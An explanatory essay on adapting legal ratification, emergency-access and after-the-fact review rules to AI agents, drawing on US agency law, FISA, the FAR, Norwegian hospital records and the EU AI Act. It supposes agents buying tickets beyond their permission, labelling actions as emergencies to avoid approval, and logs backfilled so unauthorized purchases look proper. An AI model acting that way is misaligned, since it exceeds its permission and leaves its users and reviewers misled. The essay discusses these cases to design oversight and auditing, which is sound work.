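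A principal can also lose the right to deny ratification. If the traveller tells the airline that the booking is fine, and the airline relies on this by turning down another customer, common-law courts can hold the traveller to that statement even if the traveller never decided to ratify the booking.

Legal rules have differed on whether a principal's silence counts as ratification or refusal. In Germany, a principal who doesn't answer the seller's demand for ratification within two weeks is treated as having refused. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a scholarly model code, treated the same silence as ratification, but a later version treated it as refusal. Refusal is also the better default for AI agents, for the reasons given earlier.

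People also ratify to limit a loss, like the traveller in the previous section who keeps an unwanted ticket because it is non-refundable. US law has a rule for similar cases, which the Restatement illustrates with an agent who lends the principal's money without authority to a borrower who then becomes insolvent. When the principal claims repayment in the bankruptcy, they in effect treat the loan as valid, but this doesn't release the agent from liability. By analogy, keeping the ticket shouldn't end the traveller's complaint against the company that supplied the agent, although that company's terms of service may matter more in practice.

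### Whether software can be a legal agent

These rules assume that the agent is a person. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control. According to one of its comments, a computer program can't be an agent; it is a tool, and the person who uses it bears the consequences of a malfunction, as with any other tool.

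Scholars disagree about whether the law should change. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that courts could apply agency law to programs, so that a program would bind its user when it acts within its authority. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), regard AI programs as agents that have no intentions, and would judge the people and companies that use them by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

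Whether the law treats the program as a tool or an agent affects who pays for the ticket. If the program is a tool, its order is the traveller's own order, so the airline can enforce it and there is nothing to ratify. If the program is an agent, an order beyond its limits doesn't bind the traveller unless the traveller ratifies it or had led the airline to believe the agent had authority. Treating software as a tool therefore tends to leave the user with the cost of a bad purchase, while agency law can sometimes shift that cost to the seller.

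In the US, users may be responsible for an agent's action even if they later reject it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. For example, a traveller who presses "reject" at 07:00 may still own a ticket the agent has already bought.

Ordinary ratification can still apply if a person acted through the software. Suppose an employee with a €300 spending limit tells an AI agent to buy a €450 ticket on the company's account. The employee is a legal agent, and the company can ratify or disown the purchase. Inside a company, ratification is also a useful model for reviewing an AI agent's actions, even where the law doesn't treat the software as an agent.

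### Three institutions that review afterwards

Governments and hospitals have written rules for people who act before getting the usual approval. The table compares the rules for emergency wiretaps and unauthorised purchases in the United States and for emergency access to patient records in Norway.

| | Emergency surveillance | Unauthorised purchase | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act first | The Attorney General may authorise it | Nobody | Health staff may grant themselves access |
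| What triggers the power | An emergency that can't wait for a court order | An official has already made a deal without authority | A need to see a record that normal access doesn't cover |
| When review is due | Application to a judge within seven days | The rule sets no deadline | After each use |
| What follows refusal | Surveillance stops, and the government loses most uses of the information | The deal doesn't bind the government | The hospital can act against the employee but can't undo the reading |

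The surveillance rule comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in the U.S. Code section titled *Issuance of order*. The Attorney General must reasonably determine that there is an emergency and enough facts to justify a court order. Someone must tell a judge at the time of the authorisation, and the government must handle private information under the same rules a court order would impose.

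The surveillance ends when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. If it ends without a court order, the government can't use the results as evidence. It also can't use or disclose information about Americans without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. A separate section of the U.S. Code requires the judge to ensure that Americans named in the application are notified, though the judge can postpone the notice.

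The emergency power has two features that would be useful for AI agents. It ends by itself even if the judge never answers, and the government loses something it wanted if the judge refuses. If an agent rented a server in an emergency, the server could similarly shut down at the review deadline, and any data it produced could stay locked until a person approved.

Review deadlines can also get longer over time. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 95-511* (1978), the original act, gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply to the judge. The current limit is seven days.

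The surveillance was lawful at the start because Congress had already given the Attorney General a limited power to act in an emergency, not because of the judge's later order. The Attorney General is more like an agent with standing permission to act in emergencies than one that buys a ticket without permission and hopes the user will approve it later.

The purchasing rule gives no such power. The FAR's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs US government purchases, applies when an official without authority has already agreed to buy something. The head of the contracting activity may ratify the deal, or may delegate the decision, though no lower than the chief of a contracting office. That person can do so only if all of these conditions hold:

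1. The government has received something, or will benefit from the deal.
2. The person ratifying has the authority to make such a contract.
3. The contract would have been proper if an authorised officer had made it.
4. A contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable.
5. That officer recommends payment and a lawyer agrees, unless the agency's rules do without the lawyer.
6. Money is available now and was available when the official made the deal.
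7. The ratification meets any other limits the agency has set.

The third condition is the most useful to borrow. Under it, ratification can make up for a missing signature but can't justify a purchase that nobody should have made. If a company's agent bought software from a supplier the company had banned, a manager following this rule would have to refuse to ratify the purchase, even if the software was useful and cheap.

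The FAR directs agencies to prevent unauthorised deals as far as possible, and forbids using ratification in a way that encourages them. If the official refuses to ratify a deal, the seller may have to pursue payment through a separate claims process, so a seller who trusted the wrong official carries much of the risk. The Department of Energy's *Part 1* (2025) contains a rewritten version of the regulation that moves ratification to section 1.405. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* instructs military contracting officers to use the rewritten part from 1 February 2026. The seven conditions above come from the older section 1.602-3, as effective on 13 March 2026.

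Hospitals have a strong reason to let people act before getting approval. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (Røstad, 2009) explains that care is unpredictable and that, in a crisis, a clinician's need for information takes precedence over privacy. Many record systems therefore have a "break-the-glass" function, which opens a record that the clinician couldn't normally see. Norway's *Fact sheet 14*, guidance under the health sector's code of conduct, lets staff grant themselves this access if they record the reason, and has the organisation follow up each use as a departure from its normal rules.

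If a reviewer rejects a clinician's reason for emergency access, the clinician has still read the record. To limit the harm beforehand, the design in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) identifies the records relevant to the emergency and issues a signed pass that covers only those records and expires. A clinician treating a patient with chest pain might be able to open the patient's heart records for an hour, but not their psychiatric notes.

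### When the exception becomes routine

Later review works only if reviewers can keep up. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on break-the-glass access. It found that staff used this access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception, and that the log was too large to audit.

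*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives approximate figures for a Norwegian study, which is probably this one. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by granting themselves access, and about 45% of users had done so. These figures are second-hand and don't show how many of the accesses were improper. Most may have been for ordinary care that the normal permissions didn't cover. But a reviewer is unlikely to find an employee snooping on a neighbour among tens of thousands of legitimate accesses.

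Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts for its 2014–2015 report. It found that staff had access to more health information than their work required, and that the trusts didn't systematically check who had access. In two of the four, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. A log is poor evidence of who did something if people share accounts or if an AI agent uses its owner's login.

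Reading every entry isn't realistic. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), one US health system logged over 4 million accesses to patient records in a week. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 11,000 hours, or a week of full-time work for 278 people. Hospitals usually check a log only after a complaint, or watch the records of well-known patients. The paper proposes that software first look for an innocent explanation, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, so that people examine only the unexplained accesses.

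Software can at least help people follow up quickly. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access between January and July 2018. The centre emailed a warning to about half of them on the night of the access.

A company that lets agents act before approval in emergencies should count how often they do it. If half of an agent's actions go through the emergency route, either its ordinary permissions are too narrow or it has learned to call actions emergencies so it can take them without waiting for approval. The company could also suspend the route once a set number of uses await review, like the cap on unreviewed spending described earlier.

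### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and assessing whether someone can get credit. An agent that buys its owner a plane ticket would not normally count as high-risk.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control.

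Article 14 requires people to approve an action beforehand in only one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before the organisation using the system acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Whether later review could satisfy Article 14 depends on what happens before the review. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants overnight and a recruiter reads the ranking at 09:00. If no applicant has heard the result, the recruiter can still reject the ranking before it affects anyone. If the agent emailed rejections at 02:00, the recruiter can reverse them, which is one of the powers Article 14 lists, but some applicants may already have accepted other jobs. Nobody could have stopped the agent at 02:00 unless someone was on duty. Morning review alone would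 therefore be hard to reconcile with a duty to oversee the system while it is in use. It could form part of the oversight if the agent's actions were easy to reverse and someone could interrupt the agent overnight.

An amending law delayed these duties in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

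Singapore's guidance for agents is looser than Article 14, since the lowest of IMDA's four levels of human involvement relies on later audits. A company could follow that guidance for a low-risk agent but fail to meet Article 14 if it also relied on later audits for hiring.

### What the record has to show

Ratification can make an act binding from an earlier time, but the approval itself still happened when it happened. A record should therefore contain the time of the action, the time of the sign-off, and the authority that the agent relied on when it acted. For the ticket, these could differ as follows:

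| | The agent waited | The agent had standing permission | The agent had no permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority relied on | Traveller's approval at 07:00 | Permission given at 15:00 for purchases up to €500 | None |
| Time of purchase | 07:04 | 23:00 | 23:00 |
| Time of sign-off | 07:00 | 07:00, as a review | 07:00, as retroactive approval |

If the software stores only "approved by the traveller", all three purchases look the same. An auditor couldn't tell that the last agent had spent €450 without permission.

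The harness must record the authority for an action when the action happens. If the software fills in that entry after the traveller has answered, it may enter whatever authority makes the purchase look proper. If no permission applied at 23:00, the harness should write "none" then, and nobody should be able to edit that entry in the morning. The later approval belongs in a new entry with its own time, even if it is cryptographically signed, because a valid signature with the wrong time would still mislead.

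The FAR's funding condition shows why the facts need dates too. The reviewer has to know whether funds were available when the official made the deal, which today's balance doesn't show. For the ticket, the record should keep the price, refund terms and calendar entry as the agent saw them at 23:00. It should also keep what the approval screen showed at 07:00, so that a reviewer can tell whether the traveller knew enough to ratify.

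The software should also record a refusal or a missed deadline. If the traveller rejects the purchase but can't get a refund, the record should show that the agent bought the ticket without permission and that the traveller refused to approve it. Marking the request "closed" would hide both facts. If the traveller keeps the ticket only because cancelling is useless, the software should record that they kept it and leave the authority at 23:00 as "none".
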